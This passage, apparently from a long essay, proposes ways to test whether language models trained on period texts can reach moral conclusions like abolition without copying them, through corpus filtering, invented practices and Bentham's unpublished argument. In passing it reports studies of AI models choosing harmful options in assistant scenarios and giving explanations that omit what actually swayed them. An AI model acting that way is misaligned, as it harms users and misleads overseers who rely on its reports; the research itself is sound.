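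It would only be a possible sign, because a small share of a large corpus is still a lot of text. If 1% of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens touched on slavery, and 0.1% of that condemned it, the model would still train on 540,000 tokens of condemnation, or about a thousand pages. That might well be enough for the model to memorise the view.

A source's credibility could also slow the fall. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier findings that models absorb more from sources that prove reliable elsewhere in training. If abolitionists' figures for deaths on slave ships agree with the ships' records, a model may give the abolitionists' moral claims more weight too. The model would then, in a sense, be selecting moral claims by how accurate their authors are on other matters instead of by the arguments for them.

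### Removing other text for comparison

Removing any text changes a model a little, so the researcher should also train a second model with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed instead. In Marosi and Antal's chess models, removing the training signal from the same number of random moves did not affect the skill, so the skill was lost because the replies were removed, not because the model had less to learn from. In the slavery case, the random text should come from the same kinds of publication as the abolitionist text.

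Removing some dissent that lost is also useful. Anti-Masons, who had their own American political party in the 1830s, wanted to suppress the Freemasons as a secret society. Suppose that condemnation of slavery falls from 42% to 31% without the abolitionist texts, and condemnation of Freemasonry falls from 42% to 3% without the Anti-Masonic ones. The rest of the corpus then evidently supports condemning slavery but not Freemasonry. If both fall only to 31%, the model probably condemns most things it is asked about.

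Two models trained on identical text also differ by chance, because training starts from random numbers and takes the texts in random order. Marosi and Antal measured the effect of the same removal twice in their 7-billion-parameter models, and the two results typically differed by 0.31 in log odds, or about 7 percentage points near 42%. A researcher comparing a single pair of models could easily distinguish a fall to 3% from a fall to 31%, but could not tell whether the deriving model really lost 11 points or only 4.

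### Can a model reach what no text states?

A model retrained without the dissenting texts can still reach their verdict only if it can learn things that no single document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *Connecting the Dots*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. In one task, they further trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and real cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement said that City 50337 was Paris. When asked what the city was, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average across five hidden cities. It could also often pick out the city's local food from those of neighbouring countries.

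Evans, one of the researchers, says in the interview that he had informally asked other alignment researchers whether this would work, and for most of the results they had said no. But the ability was unreliable. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both struggled with more complicated patterns. In one task that mixed two arithmetic functions without naming either, GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than chance but still poorly.

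This makes derivation from scattered premises more plausible, but the two cases differ in what training rewards. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps a model predict the distances, so training rewards the inference. In a corpus without dissent, concluding that slavery is unjust doesn't help predict anything, because no text expresses that conclusion. A model might predict planters' defensive tone a little better if it had some idea of the objection they were answering, but it could have that idea without accepting the objection. So a base model could hold all the premises without training ever having rewarded it for combining them, and the researcher may have to prompt it to do so.

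Studies of grammar give mixed results on whether models can learn a construction without direct examples. Sindlinger and colleagues review several studies in which researchers removed a construction from the training text and retrained the model. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" and found that models still handled them because of related constructions that remained. Patil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of grammar. Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training text instead of removing anything, and found that models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

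The chess experiments show how partial such knowledge can be. Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, these models' top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. So they could tell good replies from bad almost as well as models that had trained on thousands of checks. But a related model, which had checks in its text and was not trained on the replies, gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. The fully trained model gave such moves 2%.

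A model trained without abolitionist texts might also be able to recognise the better of two objections to slavery but be unlikely to object unprompted. The researcher should therefore test for both recognition and unprompted objection.

Marosi and Antal also measured how quickly the chess models regained a withheld skill. The models needed less than 1% of the training that a new model needs, or 3% to 7.5% counting a warm-up period. An arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much training as the real one, so the rest of the corpus had prepared the models for the real rule in particular. A researcher could return abolitionist and Anti-Masonic passages to a model in small, equal amounts and see which view it learned sooner. If it learned abolitionism sooner, that would suggest that the remaining texts support abolitionism, though the support might come from familiar phrasing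 as much as from reasons.

It is hard to say whether larger models would do better. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better as models grow, and Marosi and Antal found that the gap left by missing examples widens as a model improves. But comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 suggests that the ability to infer unstated things also grows. If larger models trained without dissent condemned slavery more often than smaller ones, while showing no more knowledge of the abolitionists' mottoes and newspapers, that would be quite strong evidence for derivation.

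### Removing a view instead of a fact

Filtering may remove attitudes less reliably than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing biology text left their models durably ignorant of the subject, while other teams that removed toxic text sometimes made their models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or following a set of principles. If condemning slavery is more like a propensity, a model retrained without the dissenting texts might still condemn it without doing any moral reasoning.

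Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test of this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They asked whether models behave badly partly because so much writing about AI describes AI behaving badly. They removed text about AI, 9.30% of the main corpus, and trained another 6.9-billion-parameter model without it. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful choice. On one set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the harmful option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, the figures were 40% and 22%.

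Removing a body of opinion from the training data can change the attitudes a model expresses, even when part of the tendency remains. But the main comparison has only one training run per condition and no control model trained with an equal amount of random text removed. The questions also measure how a model expects an AI to act, which is not quite the same as its moral judgment.

Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, amounting to about 1% of the training text, harmful choices on the first set fell from 45% to 9%. An equal amount about badly behaved AI raised them to 51%. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model did worse than the one trained on good examples because it had not learned the considerations against the harmful choices. A model of 1850 would have the same gap if removing abolitionism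 had also removed most descriptions of slavery.

No study seems to have removed a political or moral position from a model's training data and measured how well the retrained model could still represent it. A related paper, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), audits the filters that developers use to clean training data. Its annotators marked 54 sentences to be kept because they expressed political viewpoints. The paper warns that models trained without such viewpoints would lose the ability to represent them, but it supports this with earlier work rather than results from a retrained model.

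Views can also spread by association. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) concerns changes in a model's political beliefs after it is fine-tuned on sports team preferences. It also mentions an experiment in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave as if it belonged to the nineteenth century in other ways too. A corpus without abolitionists would still contain people who condemned cruelty to prisoners and horses. A model could extend their tone to slavery because the subjects are similar, which would go beyond repetition but fall short of reasoning. The comparison with Freemasonry would not detect this, since nobody wrote about Freemasons in that tone. It would be better to ask the model about a harsh but widely accepted practice, such as a surgeon operating without anaesthetic to save a life.

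### Models that end before, during and after a reform

Training models on texts with different cutoff dates would be a rough version of this experiment. A corpus that ends in 1780 contains much less abolitionist writing than one that ends in 1840, because the British campaign only became a mass movement in the late 1780s. A researcher could train one model on texts up to 1780, another on texts up to 1800, when the campaign was under way, and a third on texts up to 1840, after Parliament had abolished slavery in most of the empire.

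There are families of models with staggered cutoffs, though not for those years. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a set of 110-million-parameter models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, a period that spans much of the American argument over segregation. Other sets have a cutoff for every year from 2000 to 2024 and include models with up to 4 billion parameters. These cover the years in which most Americans came to accept same-sex marriage, but the case for it was already widely in print by 2000. They can therefore show how a model's answers change with the amount of dissent in its training texts, but not how it answers when those texts contain no dissent.

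But other things change along with dissent between 1780 and 1840. Writers adopt new words, or use old ones such as "humanity" and "interest" differently. Britain's economy grows less dependent on Caribbean sugar, so fewer people have a reason to defend slavery. The later corpus is also much larger, so the model trained on it is more capable. If the 1840 model condemns slavery more often than the 1780 one, any of these changes could be the cause.

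A researcher can combine the two methods by training a model on texts up to 1840 with the abolitionist passages removed, then comparing it with the 1780 model and the full 1840 model. Suppose the 1780 model condemns slavery 5% of the time, the full 1840 model 42%, and the filtered 1840 model 31%. Then 11 points of the 37-point increase depend on the removed passages, and the other 26 must come from something else that changed. To separate the effects of vocabulary and economics from the effect of corpus size, the researcher could cut the filtered corpus down to the size of the 1780 one and train again.

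### What it would cost

Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 AI processor. Computation grows roughly with parameters times training tokens. TypewriterLM has slightly more parameters than their model but trained on 140 billion tokens instead of 550 billion, so retraining it should take about 5,300 hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, that would cost around $13,000. Testing four proportions of dissenting text and two controls, with three runs of each to allow for chance, would take 18 runs and cost about $240,000.

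Tice and colleagues also found that adding their synthetic text only during the final tenth of training had most of the effect. A researcher could therefore save money by training one model with no dissent, then finishing its training 18 times with different additions, for about $37,000. However, late additions moved their base models more than the same kind of text spread throughout training, so 1% at the end isn't equivalent to 1% of the whole corpus. All 18 versions would also share any chance effects from the common part of training.

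At the other extreme, Constantin's 340-million-parameter model cost about $80, so 18 of them would cost about $1,440. That covers only rented processors, not a good home computer or the three months of daily work, most of it spent finding, dating and cleaning texts. An ablation would take even more work, since historians would have to label passages by stance.

The larger problem is that so small a model, which Constantin calls a toy, is probably not capable enough to show whether removing the dissenting texts made a difference. When Rathi and Radford tried asking medical questions of their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, they found that even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect.

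Small models are still useful for preparing the experiment. Rathi and Radford could measure how well their small models predicted medical text even when the models couldn't answer questions about it. A researcher could likewise measure how well an $80 model predicts the abolitionists' mottoes, to check whether they had been removed from the corpus. Marosi and Antal used models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters to predict, fairly accurately, how much making the examples rarer would delay a 7-billion-parameter model in learning six skills. But their method starts from the larger model's progress when trained on all the examples, so a researcher would still have to train at least one large model with the dissent left in.

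## Tests on moral cases the period texts never argued

Removing dissent from a corpus takes a lot of work and usually misses some of it. A researcher can instead leave the corpus unchanged and ask the model questions that the corpus doesn't answer. These questions can come from an argument that somebody wrote before the cutoff but didn't publish, or from a practice the researcher invents, which no writer could have discussed. Questions about later scientific discoveries are a useful comparison because the answers are easier to check.

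### Bentham's unpublished argument

Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote more than 60 manuscript pages arguing that the law should not punish sex between men. English courts could then hang people for it, and Bentham never published the essay. According to the blog Jesus in Love (2016), a fragment first appeared in print in 1931. Louis Crompton published the essay, *Offences Against One's Self* (Bentham, 1978), in two issues of the *Journal of Homosexuality*. Bentham wrote more essays on the subject in the 1810s, which had no authoritative edition until *Of Sexual Irregularities, and Other Writings on Sexual Morality* (2014).

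A model with a cutoff of 1930 or earlier can't have trained on the essay, unless a later text leaked into its training data. The versions of Ranke-4B that end in 1933, 1939 and 1946 could have trained on the fragment.

Bentham judges a crime by the harm it does. When two men have sex willingly, he says, neither is hurt. If one is unwilling, the act is a different offence, a kind of rape. He argues that other people have nothing to fear, because nobody takes part without choosing to. If others follow the example, they are only taking up a practice that hurts no one.

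Bentham then answers the reasons other writers had given for punishing sex between men. Montesquieu thought the practice made men weak. Bentham knows of no physiological argument for this, and he points out that the Greeks and Romans, among whom it was common, had a reputation for being hardier and braver than any modern nation. Voltaire thought the practice would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham replies that the food supply limits population, and that men's desire for women is far stronger than it needs to be to maintain the population. He adds that universal celibacy would end the human race, so anyone who would burn men to protect the population ought to roast monks over a slow fire. He takes the charge that women would lose husbands more seriously, because he gives women's interests the same weight as men's, but he thinks most motives for marrying would remain.

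That leaves disgust, which Bentham suspects was the real motive. He admits that the pain of disgust is real and counts as a harm, but says the disgust rests on prejudice, which argument can reduce. If disgust were enough to justify burning people, he says, a Protestant could not consistently condemn the Portuguese for burning Jews. He adds that the law helps blackmailers, because a man who has merely been alone with his accuser can't disprove the charge.

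Most of what Bentham needed for this argument was already in print, some of it in his own work.

| Step in the argument | Where a reader of 1850 could find it |
|---|---|
| Free consent removes the ground for punishing an act | Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) |
| Disgust is not a good reason to punish | The same book |
| The food supply limits population | David Hume and Adam Smith |
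| Admired Greeks practised it openly | Xenophon and Plutarch |
| The charge is easy to make falsely | Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) |
| The law should not punish it | Nothing that Bentham published |

This makes Bentham's essay a good test of whether a model can derive a moral conclusion. The researcher would ask a model trained on texts up to 1850 whether the law should punish two grown men for a private act they both agree to. The question must specify grown men because much of Bentham's ancient evidence concerns sexual relations between men and youths, which later consensus condemns.

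To match Bentham, the model would have to say that the men should not be punished, give the absence of harm as its reason, and answer at least one of the usual objections. The comparison with monks is the sort of step to look for, since it applies the objectors' reason to people they admire. Scoring each step separately would also identify a model that states that nobody is hurt but still recommends punishment. The researcher should ask about theft and assault too, in case the model opposes punishment in general.

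The tone of the answer can also help distinguish reasoning from leakage. Bentham calls the practice an abomination and a "miserable taste" while arguing that the law should not punish it. A model trained on texts up to 1850 that reached his conclusion from the same premises would probably express similar distaste. If its answer mentioned sexual orientation or equal dignity instead, leakage would be the more likely explanation.

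### Other defences that may have reached print

Bentham chose not to publish, but others may have. Thomas Cannon published a pamphlet in London in 1749 that *Translation and the homosexual canon* describes as the first known extended public defence of same-sex relations in English. Cannon fled the country, and a court sentenced his printer to a fine, prison and the pillory. The pamphlet was apparently lost until the scholar Hal Gladfelder found long excerpts in the indictment and published them in 2007. A period corpus is therefore unlikely to contain Cannon's defence, even though the pamphlet was on public sale.

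Doing History in Public's *Homosexuality in the 'Enlightenment'?* (2025) notes that defences like Bentham's were few, but that France repealed its sodomy laws in 1791. Even a text that only described French law would show a model that a country had stopped punishing sodomy. The model could then repeat the French position without Bentham's reasons, so its verdict alone would be little evidence of moral reasoning.

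By the end of the nineteenth century the problem is much worse. John Addington Symonds had defences of same-sex love printed privately in 1883 and 1891, and Havelock Ellis published *Sexual Inversion* in English in 1897. TypewriterLM and talkie both have later cutoffs. TimeCapsuleLLM's training texts end in 1875, which is early enough, but its test scores suggest that it couldn't follow the argument. A fair version of this test needs a capable model with an early cutoff, and no such model exists yet. It also needs a search of the model's training texts for defences that historians have missed.

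### An invented practice, changed one feature at a time

Bentham reverses his verdict when consent is missing. To test whether a model's verdicts also depend on features like consent, a researcher can invent a practice with slavery's moral features, describe it without slavery's usual vocabulary, and then change one feature at a time.

One such item begins, "In the marsh country, every house with a salt-pan keeps rakers, who get food and a bed for their work." Four sentences follow, each in a harsh or a mild version. The item ends with a sentence for the model to complete, "To keep rakers in this way is".

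| Feature | Harsh version | Mild version |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Men from the house carry off grown villagers at night to be rakers. | Grown villagers who wish to be rakers hear the terms and agree to them. |
| Exit | The neighbours fetch back any raker who walks away. | A raker may walk away at any new moon, and nobody follows. |
| Suffering | Rakers stand in brine until the skin of their feet splits. | Rakers wear stout boots and stop work at noon. |
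| Heredity | A raker's child becomes a raker in the same house. | A raker's child may take up any trade. |

The sentences can go together in any combination, which gives 16 versions of the story. Eight pairs of versions differ only in whether a raker can leave, so the researcher can measure how much that matters to the model:

effect of exit = average over the 8 pairs of (condemnation rate when rakers can't leave − condemnation rate when they can)

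The most useful comparisons start from the version in which everything is mild and the arrangement is acceptable, then add one harsh condition. This makes it easier to see whether that condition affects the model's verdict. If everything is harsh, giving the rakers boots should not change the verdict much, because they are still captives, so a model that reasons well and one that ignores suffering would give the same answer.

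The item also needs changes that should make no difference, such as moving the salt-pans to the other side of a river. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes prompts for having a language model make such changes by removing one inessential sentence from a dilemma or altering one trivial detail, such as the weather, while changing no more than about 10% of the text.

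Finally, the researcher can restore the vocabulary of slavery by replacing "raker" with "slave" throughout. The invented figures below show how often two imaginary models would condemn each of four versions of the practice.

| Version | Model that follows features | Model that follows words |
|---|---|---|
| All harsh, "raker" | 80% | 15% |
| All mild, "raker" | 8% | 10% |
| All harsh, "slave" | 85% | 75% |
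| All mild, "slave" | 15% | 70% |

An ordinary question about slavery resembles the third row, where both models usually condemn the practice. The first and last rows separate them easily.

No published study seems to have given a period-trained model a test like this, and the item would need care. A model of 1850 might condemn the rakers' house because contempt for the customs of remote places is common in its texts, in which case it would condemn the all-mild version too. It might also react to unpleasant words such as "brine" and "splits". The researcher can check for this by describing the same wrongs in the dry language of a government report, for example by writing that the house "does not ask the villagers whether they agree".

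A model could also recognise the all-harsh version as slavery under another name and repeat what abolitionists said about slavery. People do this too, and recognising an old wrong in an unfamiliar form is one of the abilities Hills counts as moral understanding. But it is weaker than working out a new verdict. The versions that don't resemble slavery test that better. In one of them, the rakers agree to the work, are well treated and can leave, but their children must start life as rakers. Abolitionists had much less reason to discuss an arrangement like that.

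### What altered tasks have shown in modern models

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on altered versions of 11 familiar tasks. For example, the models had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, or judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. They usually did much worse than on the familiar versions, though often better than chance, which suggests they had some general skill but relied heavily on what they had learned from the usual versions.

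Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the changed rules. The rakers item needs the same check. If a model can't correctly answer whether a raker may leave, we can't learn anything about its reasoning from its moral verdict on the arrangement.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared four models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios with people's ratings. They matched well, but the match became much worse after slight changes in wording. For instance, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. The paper concludes that the models generalise by how similar two texts look, even when their meanings differ.

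All four models are now old, and one result doesn't show that newer models have the same weakness. But historical models are mostly smaller than the ones tested, so the result is still a warning for work on them. Researchers should also test small changes that matter morally, such as "rightfully" versus "wrongfully", as well as ones that don't, because a model that ignores every small change would pass a test made up only of irrelevant ones.

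Looking inside a model for the part that does the moral judging may be no more reliable than testing the model on new cases, because features that appear to respond to moral content may be responding to a particular word. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined such features in 14 models and found that they mostly responded to the word "morally" just before the answer. When "ethically" replaced it, the features were about four fifths as active, and with "logically" about a third as active. Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence activated them hardly more than leaving the word out.

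When prompts ended in "is morally", the models distinguished more sharply between the two versions of a moral statement than between two versions of a factual one. Without "morally", this difference almost disappeared. The sentence about the rakers therefore ends in "is" rather than "is morally". The researcher should try other endings too, since any ending will favour some answers.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the term "vocabulary trap" for a case in which incidental wording changes a verdict, or the reasons for it, though the morally relevant facts are the same. The paper treats this as a hypothesis and proposes ways to test it. One test is to write paraphrases, have someone else confirm that they are morally equivalent, and run each one repeatedly. Another is to alter the suspected internal features and check whether the wording still has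 an effect. The independent check also matters for invented practices, because someone who wrote both versions of a sentence may not notice that one also suggests cruelty.

### Rediscovering physics and programming

Scientific discoveries are easier to score than moral views because people disagree far less about the right answer. The main example among period-trained models is GPT-1900, from the Machina Mirabilis project. Its developer trained some versions to reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. The model receives evidence about the photoelectric effect (in which light knocks electrons out of metal), radioactive decay, or the light given off by hot objects, and has to work out why its physics can't account for that evidence. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and the developer recommends a later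 version as the best performer.

That score is hard to interpret as rediscovery, for much the same reason that a condemnation of slavery is hard to interpret as moral reasoning. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics models build on a version that the developer had trained further on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck had proposed in December 1900 that hot objects give off energy in fixed amounts, and by 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactivity as one element turning into another. Those texts could therefore have included the key ideas for two of the three problems. The cutoff clearly excludes only Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect.

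*GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard base model included some data from after 1900. The developer made a stricter version without it and trained that version further on physics texts from before 1900. Running the same evaluation on both models would show roughly how much the later texts contribute to the results, and would not require training a new model.

Even the photoelectric effect needs careful scoring. A model that proposes that light consists of particles might be repeating Isaac Newton, who argued for this two centuries before Einstein and whose view most physicists had since abandoned. Einstein's new claim was that each particle's energy is proportional to the light's frequency. An evaluation that gave full marks for "light is made of particles" could reward the model for reviving an old dissenting view.

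Relativity has the same problem. The developer says that a related model, *GPT-1905*, has information about Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's electron theory but not about special relativity. Lorentz had published the equations at the centre of that theory by 1904, although he interpreted them differently. Levine and colleagues mention a challenge from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. But Einstein had connected gravity with acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he predicted that gravity would bend light by a measurable amount. If the corpus included his papers, it would already contain several of his steps towards the theory.

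Training can also supply the answers. The physics versions of GPT-1900 learned through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. People who know twentieth-century physics design the ratings, so the training could push the model towards that physics even if the corpus contains no modern text. Reinforcement learning on moral questions would have the same flaw. The physics models are also unsuitable for moral tests because the developer removed strong opinions, political positions and some moral judgments from the conversations used to train them.

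Programming avoids the problem of precursors, because nothing like Python existed in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and similar models 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test, with example programs in the prompt, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. Scores rose slowly but steadily with model size, but were far below those of models trained on the web. They suggest that the cipher solution, which changed a plus sign to a minus, indicates an understanding of inverse functions. That is a reasonable guess, but in 100 attempts a model could also make the right one-character change by luck. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

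This way of counting suits programs because a computer can run every attempt and find the one that works. It would be useless for moral questions because no independent check can pick out the right answer. A model that condemns a practice once in 100 answers and approves of it in the rest has not discovered that the practice is wrong.

### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

A model might condemn the keeping of rakers and explain that they never agreed to the work. That is a good explanation, but the model might have given the same verdict without it. Some evidence suggests that models' written reasoning leaves out what influenced them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned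 the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint about 25% of the time.

Those results are a good reason to test a moral explanation before relying on it, although the models are no longer current and leaving out one influence doesn't make the other stated reasons false. In the rakers' case, the researcher could have the model write its reasons first, then replace them with irrelevant text of the same length before it gives a verdict. If the model condemns the practice just as often, the written reasons probably weren't needed. The researcher could also change one reason from "they never agreed" to "they agreed", remove the original story so that it can't contradict the change, and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. Both tests are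 necessary because a model could pass the second by reading the altered reason correctly, even if it normally reaches its verdicts some other way.

Another approach is to train a model to give better moral arguments and hope that its judgments improve too. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma 4. They encoded 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that each encoded dilemma contained two duties that could not both be fulfilled. The model wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma, then compared them in pairs and chose the better ones. Training rewarded it for writing arguments that won.

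The trained model became more decisive, but its moral judgment didn't improve.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

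The model's style also changed, with "because" appearing less often and "must" more often, whichever ethical theory it had to argue from. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that the method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance. They also found that the model's private reasoning and its published answer shared fewer words after training, which they think could separate the stated justification from the verdict. They ran each version of the training only once, at one model size, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the overall pattern recurred in two variations of the experiment.

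Consistency was also easy to produce. Four worked examples in the prompt cut the untrained model's rate of changed verdicts to 2.1%, lower than the rate after training, but made it accept the user's framing far more often. So a historical model that gives the same verdict on the rakers every time, in firm and well-argued prose, may still be reasoning badly.

Researchers could easily apply the measure in the third row to the rakers. It presents the same dispute as told by each side and counts how often the model agrees with both. The householder could describe the salt-pan in one prompt and a raker could describe it in another, with the facts kept identical. If the model approves of the practice when the householder describes it and condemns it when the raker does, its verdict depends on who is speaking, and the reasons it gives each time can't explain the difference.
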